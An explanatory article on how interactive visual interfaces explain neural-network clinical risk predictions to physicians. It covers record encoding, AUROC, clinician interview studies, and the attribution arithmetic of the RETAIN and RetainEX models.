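# Interactive visual interfaces that explain clinical predictions to physicians: how they are designed and evaluated

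## Patient records, prediction models and the need for an explanation

Hospitals keep a dated record of each patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and operations. Researchers train neural networks on these records to estimate the probability of a specific event within a set time, such as a patient developing heart failure or a pregnancy ending early. These networks are called prediction models. The interfaces described here show the prediction on screen next to an explanation of what in the record produced it. A clinician (any professional who cares for patients) can then click, filter or edit to look further.

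The prediction models are fairly recent. Morid, Sheng and Dunbar (2021), in *Time Series Prediction Using Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare*, found 77 studies that met their criteria by late 2021, and 77% of them appeared after 2018. Researchers most often tried to predict death, heart failure, readmission to hospital and the diagnoses at the next visit.

### One patient's record as a sequence of vectors

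For a prediction model, a patient's record is a list of visits in date order. At each visit, the hospital's software stores codes from separate standard catalogues for diagnoses, drugs and procedures (which include tests as well as operations). *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), a paper about a network with a built-in explanation, describes a patient who had skin complaints for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and fatty deposits in the coronary arteries, and finally a diagnosis of heart failure. The example below shows a similar record, with invented dates and only six codes.

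| Visit | Skin disorder | Skin lesion removed | Irregular heartbeat | Heart valve disease | Coronary artery disease | Anticoagulant drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 219 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Day 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a vector, here a list of numbers in a fixed order. The visit on day 40 becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), where a 1 means that someone entered the code at that visit and a 0 means only that nobody did. The patient may well have had valve disease on day 219 without anyone looking for it.

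Real records are much wider and mostly empty. Choi and colleagues used data from 263,683 patients of Sutter Health, an American health system. The data had 615 columns, with an average of 54 visits per patient and about three codes per visit. An average patient's full grid therefore has about 33,500 cells, of which about 165 contain a 1. No clinician could read that grid, so much of the design work on these interfaces goes into deciding which few cells to show.

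The 615 columns are already a simplification, because the researchers merged the diagnosis catalogue's around 14,000 codes into 283 groups. In an earlier paper, *Doctor AI*, the same team (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2015) justified merging by pointing out that the catalogue splits tuberculosis of the lung into 70 subcategories, when knowing that a patient probably has the disease is enough to alert a doctor. Merging seems reasonable for prediction, but it limits how specific any later explanation can be, because a display cannot attribute a prediction to a subtype that the model never received.

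For a laboratory value or a blood pressure, the vector holds the measurement itself instead of a 0 or 1. The order of the rows does not show how much time passed between them, so some models add the timing as an extra number. In Doctor AI, for example, each visit's vector also contains the time since the previous visit.

### From the record to a risk

The simplest way to get a risk from such a grid is to count how often each code occurs, multiply each count by a weight, and add up the results. This is roughly what logistic regression does, and its weights are easy to inspect because there is only one per code. But counting ignores the order of events. A patient whose heart trouble came years ago can have the same counts, and so the same predicted risk, as one whose heart trouble started last month.

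A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps the order. It works through the visits one at a time and carries a running summary forward, which is itself a list of numbers. At each visit the network combines the new vector with the old summary to produce a new summary. After the last visit, one more calculation squeezes the final summary into a number between 0 and 1:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), and risk = σ(w · h_T + b)

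Here x_t is the vector for visit t, h_t is the summary after that visit, T is the last visit, and σ is the squeezing function. The function f is the same at every visit. The network learns f, w and b from data.

In Doctor AI, f is a gated recurrent unit, a common design in which each number in the new summary is a weighted average of the old number and a newly computed candidate. The network calculates the weights from the current visit and the old summary. Depending on these weights, an early diagnosis can remain in the summary through fifty routine visits or fade after two.

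To set the weights, researchers train the network on patients whose outcomes they already know. They measure how far the predicted probabilities fall from the actual outcomes, adjust all the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat this many times. They must first define the outcome. Choi and colleagues counted a patient as having heart failure if qualifying codes appeared at three or more visits within twelve months. Their model therefore estimates the probability that this pattern of codes will appear, which is close to the probability of heart failure but not quite the same.

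### What AUROC measures

Papers on these models nearly always report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of patients with the event whom the model flags against the share of patients without the event whom it flags, for every possible cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler interpretation of the area. Among all pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not, AUROC is the share in which the model gave the higher probability to the patient who had it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

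The worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data included 434 women with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one, which makes 199,640 possible pairs of one woman from each group. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, which means it gave the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability in about 91% of these pairs.

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, although the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. Calibration is a separate property that describes whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event.

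There is also no AUROC above which a model becomes useful, because usefulness depends on the decision. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation whenever the risk is 10% or higher accepts up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable cut-off for ADNEX between 5% and 40%. A study that shows physicians an explained prediction relies on a similar cut-off, even if its designers did not state one.

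### Why the network's own numbers do not help

AUROC measures a model's performance across a population, but a clinician who sees a predicted risk of, say, 25% for one patient wants to know what led to that prediction.

Looking inside the network does not answer that. The running summary in Doctor AI is a list of 2,000 numbers, and the network uses three grids of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, 12 million in all, just to carry the summary from one visit to the next. Nobody assigned a meaning to any entry. Training adjusted all the weights together, solely to improve the final prediction. A diagnosis of valve disease changes many entries, and every later visit mixes them again. A clinician could do nothing with the knowledge that entry 714 was −0.3 after the last visit. If the network were trained again from a different random start, entry 714 would probably track something else.

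This is what people mean when they call a network a black box. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, argue that this opacity matters more in medicine than elsewhere, because hospitals mostly expect such systems to advise a person who then decides. That person needs a way to judge whether to accept each piece of advice. The paper also argues that explanations can expose bias against ethnic or social groups and help developers find faults.

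Ghassemi and co-authors, however, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency or protection from bias often credited to them for individual patients. Bernard, Gotz and colleagues cite this argument in *AI-Centered Grand Challenges in Visual Analytics for Healthcare*, a report from a 2025 workshop. On this view, hospitals would do better to test a model thoroughly, on their own patients and on those of other hospitals. Medicine already uses many drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood because trials support them. But validation measures how often a model is wrong without identifying the patients for whom it is wrong. Explanations would add something validation cannot if they helped clinicians identify those patients, but whether they do is an empirical question.

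### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation gives the reasons for a single prediction, such as this patient's 25% risk. Typically, it might attribute most of the risk to the valve disease at the last visit, with a small reduction for the anticoagulant. A global explanation describes what the model generally responds to across all patients. For example, recent heart diagnoses might raise the predicted risk, while skin diagnoses hardly change it.

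Global and local explanations can disagree. If a drug raises the predicted risk in half of patients and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its global average effect will be near zero. A clinician who relied on that average would misread the prediction for almost everyone who takes the drug. Clinicians treating a patient therefore mostly need local explanations, while someone deciding whether a hospital should adopt the model also needs global ones.

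Most local explanations in this field use feature attribution, which Jin and colleagues define as assigning each input a score for its contribution to the output. Each 1 in the table above would get a score, positive if the code raised the risk and negative if it lowered it.

### Built in, or added after training

Designers can either build a model that a person can follow, or train whichever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain it. *Intelligent systems in healthcare* (Cálem, Moreira and Jorge, 2024) describes interfaces in which the prediction model is itself a set of if-then rules, so the rules on screen are the ones that produced the prediction. In other interfaces, a second program learns rules that imitate a black-box model. These rules may look the same on screen, but they can be wrong about the model because the imitation may be inexact.

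Jin and colleagues argue that any simple explanation of a truly complex model must leave out or distort part of what the model does. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed, and it is separate from whether the explanation sounds medically sensible. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is arguably the worst case, since the clinician has no reason to doubt it.

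The traditional argument against always building readable models is that they predict less well. Jin and colleagues think that newer methods have reduced this trade-off, and Bernard and colleagues report critics who want inherently readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they are feasible. RETAIN is a compromise, a recurrent network designed so that its prediction splits into a sum of contributions, one for each code at each visit.

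### Visual analytics

An explanation of a record with 165 entries is still a lot to take in, and graphics can help. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) defines visual analytics as an approach that "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualisations" to help people reason about large and complex data. A timeline of visits qualifies if clicking on a visit shows the codes behind its score, or if removing a diagnosis makes the program recompute the risk. A printed risk chart does not qualify, because readers cannot query it.

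Ooge, Štiglic and Verbert, in *Explaining artificial intelligence with visual analytics in healthcare*, reviewed 71 such systems and analysed four ways in which they explain an algorithm: visualisation, interaction, shepherding and direct explanation. Visualisation shows the data and the output so that patterns become visible. Interaction lets users select, filter and change things to find out how the algorithm behaves. Shepherding, in the ordinary sense of the word, guides users through the analysis. Direct explanation gives the reason itself, for instance as a ranked list of codes with scores. "Explanation" has a broader meaning here than in the machine-learning literature, since a system that computes no attribution can still count as explaining if its users can work out from the picture what the algorithm did.

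In a narrower review, Cálem and colleagues searched four databases in March 2024 and kept 42 interfaces that could serve medical diagnosis, excluding those meant for patients. The most common output was a score for each input, usually drawn as a bar chart. Other interfaces showed similar patients, or the changes to the record that would have led to a different prediction. The reviewers sorted the designs into five clusters by main output and main style of interaction: charts with menus and sliders, charts that users manipulate directly, images, network diagrams, and a single interface that used dialogue in ordinary language. Only two interfaces matched their description of tools designed to fit into an expert's existing workflow, with predictions available on request. None gave clinicians a way to dispute a prediction and have the dispute settled.

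### Trust, decisions and use

People who build these interfaces claim that clinicians will trust the model more, make better decisions and use the system. They tend to present each effect as leading to the next. For example, Antweiler and Fuchs (2025) write in *Trust at every step* that a lack of trust hinders the acceptance of decision support systems based on machine learning, which implies that a display that raises trust should also raise use. Each of these connections might be real, but each needs its own evidence.

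Trust here means a clinician's stated attitude to the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A higher score is desirable only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Bernard and colleagues treat too much trust and too little as the same kind of problem, and want systems that encourage informed scepticism. Researchers cannot distinguish well-placed trust from credulity using a questionnaire that physicians fill in after seeing a handful of correct predictions.

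To show that an explanation improves decisions, researchers need cases with a known right answer and a count of how often clinicians reach it. The comparison group must see the prediction without the explanation, because if it sees neither, any improvement may come from the prediction alone. Some of the predictions must also be wrong, so that researchers can measure over-reliance. Reliance is what clinicians do with the system's output, as opposed to what they say about it, and over-reliance is following a wrong prediction. An explanation that makes every prediction more persuasive will improve decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong, but a test with only correct predictions will show only the improvement.

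To show that clinicians use a display, researchers need to record who opens it in a working hospital, how often, and whether they keep opening it after the novelty wears off, which takes months. An experiment that requires participants to look at the screen cannot show this. Frequent use also does not establish that a display is beneficial, since clinicians may open it every day because hospital policy requires it. They may also ignore a helpful display because it requires a separate login.

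## Deciding who will use the interface and for which decision

Before drawing anything, designers need to decide who will use the interface, what that person is deciding, how much time they have and what they should do if the risk is high. A tool used for the wrong decision can give bad advice. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cite INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. Other researchers used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. Explaining each prediction would not have helped, because an explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong for the decision.

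In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) proposed a procedure in which designers first describe who the user is, when and where they will see the explanation, and why they want it. The description of the user covers their expertise and their relationship to the system, so a doctor who helps to develop a model and later uses it on the ward has different needs at each stage. The four possible reasons for wanting an explanation are to check the system, to improve it, to learn from it, or to show that it meets legal or other standards. Designers then use these answers to decide what the explanation contains (one prediction or the whole model, for example) and how to display it.

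The framework has no separate question about the action, although Barda and colleagues suspected from experience that clinicians are less likely to use a prediction they cannot act on. Some evidence suggests that a clear action matters even without an explanation. *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis for patients* (Staes, Beck and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which oncologists received prompts to discuss prognosis and goals with cancer patients whom a model had identified as high-risk. The rate of these conversations was 13.5% with the prompts and 3.4% without them, even though the oncologists may not have known why the model had picked a particular patient.

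### The same model for three users

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the risk that a patient's heart failure will get worse. A bedside physician on a busy ward may have under a minute to decide whether to see this patient before the others. The screen should show the current risk, how it has changed since yesterday and the two or three measurements behind the change. The raw values should be one click away, because a faulty reading may have caused the change.

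A consultant (a senior specialist) who sees the same patient every few months may have fifteen minutes to decide whether to change long-term treatment. Changes since yesterday matter little to this decision, so a useful display would cover months or years. It would also mark when each drug started and use words the consultant can repeat to the patient. The consultant also has time for what-if edits, changing an item in the record to see the new prediction.

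Clinical researchers need global explanations, filters and access to the underlying data. Alerts would not help them, because they are not deciding anyone's care while they use the interface.

Clinicians draw similar distinctions. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each. Two thought a model made of many rules would be too complicated to use on the spot, though such models might still suit research. For *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States. One valued highlighted words for saving time but thought written reasons would give more depth if there were more time to read them.

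### What intensive care staff asked for

Barda and colleagues tried out their framework on a model that predicts death among children in intensive care in Pittsburgh. They drew five mock-ups based on SHAP, a feature-attribution method. The mock-ups differed, for example, in whether they grouped related measurements and whether they gave the risk as a probability or as odds. Twenty-one nurses and physicians discussed them in 2019, in three focus groups of about 90 minutes each.

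All the participants preferred percentages and grouped measurements. The nurses wanted a simple, static display that would help them intervene or justify calling a physician, whereas the physicians wanted to explore the data and work out which patients needed attention first. This difference is plausible, but it may partly reflect how one conversation went, because all the nurses attended the same session.

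Participants also wanted context that attribution scores do not contain. A predicted risk of 40% worried them more if they knew the usual risk was 2%. A patient whose risk had been high for days might concern them less than one whose risk was lower but had just risen. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, could raise the predicted risk, but the score would mean much less if staff had sedated the child.

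The final design showed the usual risk next to the predicted risk and linked each bar to the raw values and their history. It left out the trend in risk because the researchers had set out to explain single predictions. It also left out treatments such as sedation, which they assumed the hospital's record system would show. The paper does not report a test of this final version.

The researchers' demonstration model also shows why designers should decide when the interface will be used. Its data stopped 24 hours before death for children who died but ran until discharge for survivors. The AUROC of 0.94 therefore partly reflects the difference between a child a day from death and one about to go home, which is easier to detect than the differences staff must judge on an ordinary morning.

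### Mock-ups that exposed a misreading

Staes and colleagues designed a display for oncologists considering another line of treatment for a patient with an advanced solid tumour. They went through five rounds of design and interviewed 13 oncologists from one cancer institute, using patient vignettes and static mock-ups.

The model produces a number, and the software labels the patient's chance of surviving six months "low" or "likely" depending on whether the number is above or below 30%. Early on, members of the design team mistook this number for the patient's expected survival. Later mock-ups showed the 30% cut-off, and readers mistook the cut-off for the patient's chance of survival. One oncologist could not see why anyone had "arbitrarily picked 30 percent as being good". The team removed both numbers and showed the six-month survival of similar patients instead. A chart of feature attributions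 would not have exposed the problem, because the chart could explain the number correctly while readers still misunderstood what the number meant.

The term "low risk" was also confusing on a survival chart because it meant high survival. One oncologist objected that a "good" chance means different things to doctors and patients.

The oncologists also expected the model to use the type of cancer and where it had spread. The team added both, although they had very low SHAP scores. This may well have prevented immediate disbelief, but it made the model look more plausible without making it noticeably more accurate. Staes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate whether the oncologists' expectation was right.

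Overall, these oncologists cared less about how the model had reached its output than about what the output meant for the patient and how to talk about it. Staes and colleagues contrast this with tools for urgent decisions, such as warnings of low oxygen during anaesthesia, where other researchers have put more weight on the reasons for a prediction. This may be because an anaesthetist needs to know the cause in order to fix it, whereas an oncologist can do little about most of the factors behind a poor prognosis.

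### Reasons from inside the model and evidence from outside it

Clinicians who ask why a prediction is high may want to know how the model reached it, or they may want independent evidence that it is right. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) call the first explanation and the second justification in *CheXplain*. Their system displays findings from chest X-rays rather than predictions from patient records, but the distinction applies to both.

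The project began with a survey of 39 referring physicians, who send patients for X-rays, and 38 radiologists, who interpret them. Both groups answered matching questions about how radiologists explain their findings, and the referring physicians also answered questions about a hypothetical AI radiologist. Only a third of the referring physicians said they would trust the AI, whereas 38 of the 39 would probably trust a human radiologist. They were more likely to want an explanation when they thought the AI was wrong or were unsure who was right. This suggests that an explanation should be easy to open when the physician and the AI disagree, but need not always fill the screen. However, the questions were speculative because few such systems were in clinical use.

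Xie and colleagues concluded that radiologists need more explanation and referring physicians more justification, such as an earlier X-ray of the same patient or the prevalence of the disease. Three physicians then helped design eight features, five of which were justifications. However, when four physicians and two medical students tried a working prototype, two of the physicians wrongly assumed that the AI had analysed the earlier X-rays shown on the screen. Designers who add outside evidence therefore need to mark which items the model used.

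Another of the eight features was an urgent mode that showed only the most significant findings. One of the medical students still wanted to see everything, so the amount of detail a user wants does not depend only on how much time they have.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each saw the same prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen, with three different explanations:

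- a SHAP bar chart of seven laboratory values
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to those values that would have lowered the predicted risk
- a rule from a method called Anchors, which gave two laboratory values as sufficient for a high risk.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They liked the quick overview, but some asked for normal ranges and for trends over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. Six participants misread the rows of the counterfactual table as a time series. Many found the two-value rule too simple, and one said it only repeated what they already knew. Eight wanted a combination of explanations.

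Röber and colleagues' interviewees also tended to prefer bar charts of feature importance, although one found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". Hou and Wang found different preferences when they asked 32 participants, mostly nurses, about predictions of death based on intensive care admission notes. Fifteen preferred short written reasons, and 12 preferred words highlighted by LIME, a method that alters or removes words and records how the prediction changes. Nobody put highlights based on attention weights first, and 21 participants complained that these marked irrelevant words, including "of" and "with". More participants said that seeing similar past patients increased their trust than said so about either kind of highlighting, but similar patients came last for use in practice.

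These rankings depend on the options researchers offer. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, an interview study about devices that adjust their own stimulation of the nervous system, only three of 20 clinicians spontaneously showed interest in formal explanation methods.

### What clinicians request and what the methods supply

A SHAP score for potassium shows how far the patient's potassium moved the prediction away from the model's average. It does not show whether the potassium is abnormal, whether it is rising or what to do about it. Designers can provide much of this information without a new explanation method, by adding normal ranges, earlier values and current treatments from the record.

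Choosing an action is harder to support because counterfactuals look like advice, but they describe how the model's output would change, which may not be how the patient would respond. One cardiologist in Haas and colleagues' study feared that a counterfactual with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to order a transfusion, which would be the wrong step. Another participant noted that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain that strongly affects the prediction. Haas and colleagues' planned system instead bases the recommended action on the level of risk, with routine checks for a risk of up to 33%, closer monitoring for a moderate risk and an alert for a risk above 67%.

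Clinicians also ask about the model itself. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts, who wanted displays to describe the patients used for training so that clinicians could judge whether their own patient was similar. They also asked for specific warnings and for performance measures more clinically meaningful than AUROC. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of these interviews, found that clinicians emphasised how to act on an output, while the AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance. A development team without clinicians would probably not notice this difference.

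### Preferring a display and deciding better

None of these studies measured whether clinicians made better decisions, and people can prefer an explanation that has little to do with the model. The written reasons that Hou and Wang's participants liked best came from GPT-4, a separate language model. Hou and Wang gave it the admission note and the predicted outcome, and asked for reasons for and against. GPT-4 had no access to the prediction model's calculations, so its reasons could sound plausible without reflecting how that model reached its prediction. Hou and Wang also excluded examples with obviously incorrect content, so the survey could not test whether participants would notice a bad explanation.

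Satisfaction scores may also not reflect real improvements. Staes and colleagues' display scored an average of 5.8 out of 7 in the fourth round and 5.6 in the fifth, although the team had fixed several problems in between. Only five people responded in the fourth round and four in the fifth, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a comparison of explanation methods, warns of unwarranted trust in wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, calls for studies that compare predictions with and without explanations. Early interviews can reveal misreadings with little effort before anyone builds the software, but they cannot replace such studies.

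### Requirements for one invented case

In this invented example, a cardiologist in an outpatient clinic sees a patient with an irregular heartbeat and heart valve disease, and a model predicts a 25% risk of heart failure within a year. The clinic has agreed to order a heart ultrasound when the predicted risk is 20% or higher, accepting up to four ultrasounds in patients who will not develop heart failure for each one in a patient who will.

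| Question | Answer | What the display needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | A cardiologist with no training in machine learning | Percentages and clinical terms, without SHAP units |
| What is the decision? | Order an ultrasound now or wait for the next visit | The event and the period next to the risk: "heart failure within 12 months" |
| How much time is there? | Two minutes of a 15-minute appointment | The risk and its three largest contributions first, with the rest on request |
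| What should a high risk lead to? | An ultrasound | The recommendation in words, so that nobody mistakes the 20% cut-off for the patient's risk |
| What is the risk compared with? | 6% for a typical patient at this clinic, and 11% for this patient three months ago | Both figures beside the 25%, and normal ranges beside laboratory values |
| What else could change the interpretation? | The patient recently started an anticoagulant | Start dates for drugs, and a mark on every item that the model used |
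| When should the cardiologist ignore the prediction? | When the patient is over 85, because the training data included nobody that old | A specific warning in place of the risk |

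## Building the explanation into a recurrent network

The cardiologist in the clinic example needs to know the three largest contributions to a 25% risk. An ordinary RNN cannot provide them, because by the last visit it has repeatedly mixed every diagnosis into the running summary.

Attention weights alone do not solve this. The network computes an attention weight for each visit, which sets how much that visit counts in the prediction. It usually applies these weights to the running summaries. The summary after visit 10 already contains information from visits 1 to 9, so a high weight on visit 10 does not show that anything recorded at that visit mattered.

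RETAIN uses its recurrent networks only to compute weights. It applies those weights to a simple encoding of each visit that contains no information from other visits.

### RETAIN in five steps

To predict heart failure after visit T, the model of Choi and colleagues makes these calculations:

1. It turns each visit's list of 0s and 1s into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding: v_t = W x_t. The grid W has one column of 128 numbers for each code, so v_t is just the sum of the columns for the codes entered at that visit.
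2. A first RNN goes through the embeddings from the last visit to the first and produces a summary g_t at each. The model reduces each summary to a single number, e_t = w_α · g_t + b_α, and rescales these numbers into visit weights: α_t = exp(e_t) / Σ_j exp(e_j). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
3. A second RNN goes through the visits in the same reverse order and produces summaries h_t. From each one the model computes a list of 128 numbers between −1 and 1: β_t = tanh(W_β h_t + b_β).
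4. The model adds up the weighted visits: o = Σ_t α_t (β_t ⊙ v_t), where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.
5. It converts the result into a risk: σ(w_out · o + b).

The visit weight α_t multiplies every code in a visit equally, so it cannot distinguish between two codes from the same visit. RETAIN uses β_t for that. β_t has one entry for each position in the embedding and none for individual codes, although descriptions of RETAIN often call it the importance of each code. The same β_t affects two codes differently because their columns in W differ.

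Choi and colleagues compare the reverse order to a doctor looking back from the present. It also has a more practical purpose, because if the RNNs ran forwards, e_1 and β_1 would be the same whether the model was predicting after the second visit or the fiftieth. Running the RNNs backwards means they process the newest visit first, so it can affect how the model weights every earlier visit.

### Accuracy compared with an ordinary RNN

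Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, using the codes from the 18 months before diagnosis (or before a matching date for controls). RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705 and an ordinary two-layer RNN had 0.8706, each with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so there was no detectable loss of accuracy. Logistic regression on code counts had an AUROC of 0.7900. RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the training data, while the ordinary RNN needed 10, and each pass took about the same time for both.

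The patient from the opening example, with skin complaints followed by heart disease, had a predicted risk of 24.7%. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart disease came first, the risk fell to 9.0%, although the code counts were the same.

The basic version uses the order of the visits but ignores their dates. Giving the two RNNs the logarithm of the number of days since the first visit raised the AUROC by only 0.003.

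### What RetainEX changed

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) adapts RETAIN for an interface where users edit a patient's record and see the new predicted risk. Its network, RetainEX, makes three main changes to RETAIN.

The first change replaces each of the two RNNs with a pair, one reading the visits forwards and the other backwards, so the weights for a visit depend on what happened both before and after it.

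RetainEX also takes the time since the previous visit, Δt, as input in three forms: Δt itself, 1/Δt and 1/log(e + Δt). For a gap of 7 days these are 7, 0.14 and 0.44, and for 180 days they are 180, 0.006 and 0.19. 1/Δt drops quickly and mostly separates short gaps from each other, while 1/log(e + Δt) falls slowly. Training determines how much the network uses each form. Because time is an input, a user can move a visit to another date and get a new prediction, which the basic version of RETAIN would not provide.

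Finally, RetainEX replaces RETAIN's single embedding grid with two. It uses the first to compute α and β, and the second for the weighted sum in step 4. Kwon and colleagues added the second grid so that users could correct a code's contribution without also changing the attention weights.

### Why the scores add up

After RetainEX has computed α and β, only multiplication and addition remain before the final squeezing function. This makes it possible to split the prediction exactly. Kwon and colleagues leave out the constant b, so the number that goes into the squeezing function is

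s = w_out · o = w_out · Σ_t α_t (β_t ⊙ v_t)

Each v_t is the sum of the columns W[:,c] for the codes c entered at visit t, where W is now the second embedding grid. Substituting this and moving the sums to the front gives

s = Σ_t Σ_c α_t w_out · (W[:,c] ⊙ β_t)

Each term belongs to one code at one visit. It is that code's contribution score:

s(t,c) = α_t w_out · (W[:,c] ⊙ β_t)

The scores add up to s, and the risk is the logistic function of s, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Adding the scores within a visit gives a score for the visit. The same derivation works for RETAIN, except that s also includes a term b, which belongs to no code. If the record contains a measurement instead of a 0 or 1, its score also has to be multiplied by the measured value.

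In this invented example, a patient has two visits. Hypertension appears at both and aspirin at the second. The embedding has only two dimensions, and its columns are (1.2, 0.4) for hypertension and (0.3, 1.0) for aspirin. The output weights are w_out = (1, −0.5).

| Visit and code | α_t | β_t | W[:,c] ⊙ β_t | Multiplied by w_out and added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hypertension | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.60, 0.08) | 0.56 | 0.168 |
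| 2, hypertension | 0.7 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.96, 0.16) | 0.88 | 0.616 |
| 2, aspirin | 0.7 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.40) | 0.04 | 0.028 |

The total is 0.812 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^(−0.812)), or about 69%. The same diagnosis contributes almost four times as much at the second visit as at the first, mostly because α is larger.

The scores are in log-odds (the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk), not percentage points. A score of 0.5 raises a 50% risk to 62%, but a 5% risk only to 8%. Few clinicians will do this conversion themselves when a display labels a bar "+0.5".

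Without b, a total score of zero means a risk of 50%, but only one in 11 patients in Kwon and colleagues' data had the disease. The scores have to add up to about −2.3 to give a patient that average risk of 9%. Many ordinary codes therefore probably have negative scores just to bring ordinary patients down to a realistic risk, and a clinician could easily mistake such a score for a sign that the code is protective.

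### Deleting a code changes the other scores

Removing aspirin would lower the total by aspirin's score of 0.028 if α and β stayed the same. However, the network computes both from the whole record and recomputes them after any edit, so the total may change by a different amount.

The table below shows three possible results of deleting aspirin from the invented record. For simplicity, only α changes, though in a real network β usually would too.

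| After deleting aspirin | α_1, α_2 | Hypertension, visit 1 | Hypertension, visit 2 | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay the same | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.616 | 0.784 | 68.7% |
| Weight moves to visit 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.440 | 0.720 | 67.3% |
| Weight moves to visit 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.792 | 0.848 | 70.0% |

In the second row the total falls by 0.092, more than three times aspirin's score. In the third row the total rises, even though aspirin had a positive score.

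For example, Choi and colleagues added two kinds of drug, antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, to the heart patient's record from day 219 onwards, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative scores, and the scores for valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit also shrank, although nobody had edited those entries.

In RETAIN, editing a visit can change β only at that visit and earlier ones, because the RNN runs backwards through the visits, but it can change every α, because the α values must add up to 1. In RetainEX, an edit can change both α and β at every visit.

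A contribution score therefore divides up the prediction that the network made for the current record. Seeing what the network would predict for a different record requires a what-if edit. An interface that offers both should probably warn users that the two will give different results.

The visit weights are even less suitable as an explanation on their own. Jin and colleagues caution against reading attention directly as contribution in medicine. In RETAIN, for example, α is always positive, so a visit with a large α may have raised or lowered the risk.

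### Tests on Korean insurance records

Kwon and colleagues trained RetainEX on a national sample of Korean health insurance records covering about 1.4 million people. The network received a patient's records for the first six months of a year and predicted whether a first diagnosis of heart failure would follow, or of cataract in a separate test. The researchers matched each diagnosed patient, who had at least five earlier visits, with ten others of the same gender and age group who had a similar number of visits. This gave 63,030 patients for heart failure and 117,612 for cataract. They kept a quarter of each group for testing.

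These are the 2018 results:

| Network | Heart failure, AUROC | Heart failure, average precision | Cataract, AUROC | Cataract, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RNN | 0.906 | 0.694 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.729 | 0.959 | 0.835 |
| RetainEX without time | 0.946 | 0.769 | 0.975 | 0.870 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.975 | 0.878 |

Average precision rewards a model for having few false alarms among the patients it ranks highest. A random ranking would score about 0.09 here.

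For heart failure, RetainEX achieved most of its AUROC gain over RETAIN without time information, but adding that information accounted for slightly more than half of the gain in average precision. Kwon and colleagues credit the second embedding grid for the improvement without time information. But RetainEX also reads in both directions, unlike RETAIN, so the improvement could have come from either change or both. For cataract, adding the time between visits did not change the AUROC.

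The predicted risks would also need correcting before a clinician saw them. The researchers set the proportion of patients with the disease at one in 11, far higher than in the general population. AUROC does not detect this problem. Kwon and colleagues also found that the best cut-off for separating the two groups was near 0.2, well below the 0.5 that a user might assume.

When Kwon and colleagues used RETAIN to predict the main diagnosis at a patient's next visit, it did worse than a baseline that repeated the patient's most frequent past diagnosis.

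### What a high score may reflect

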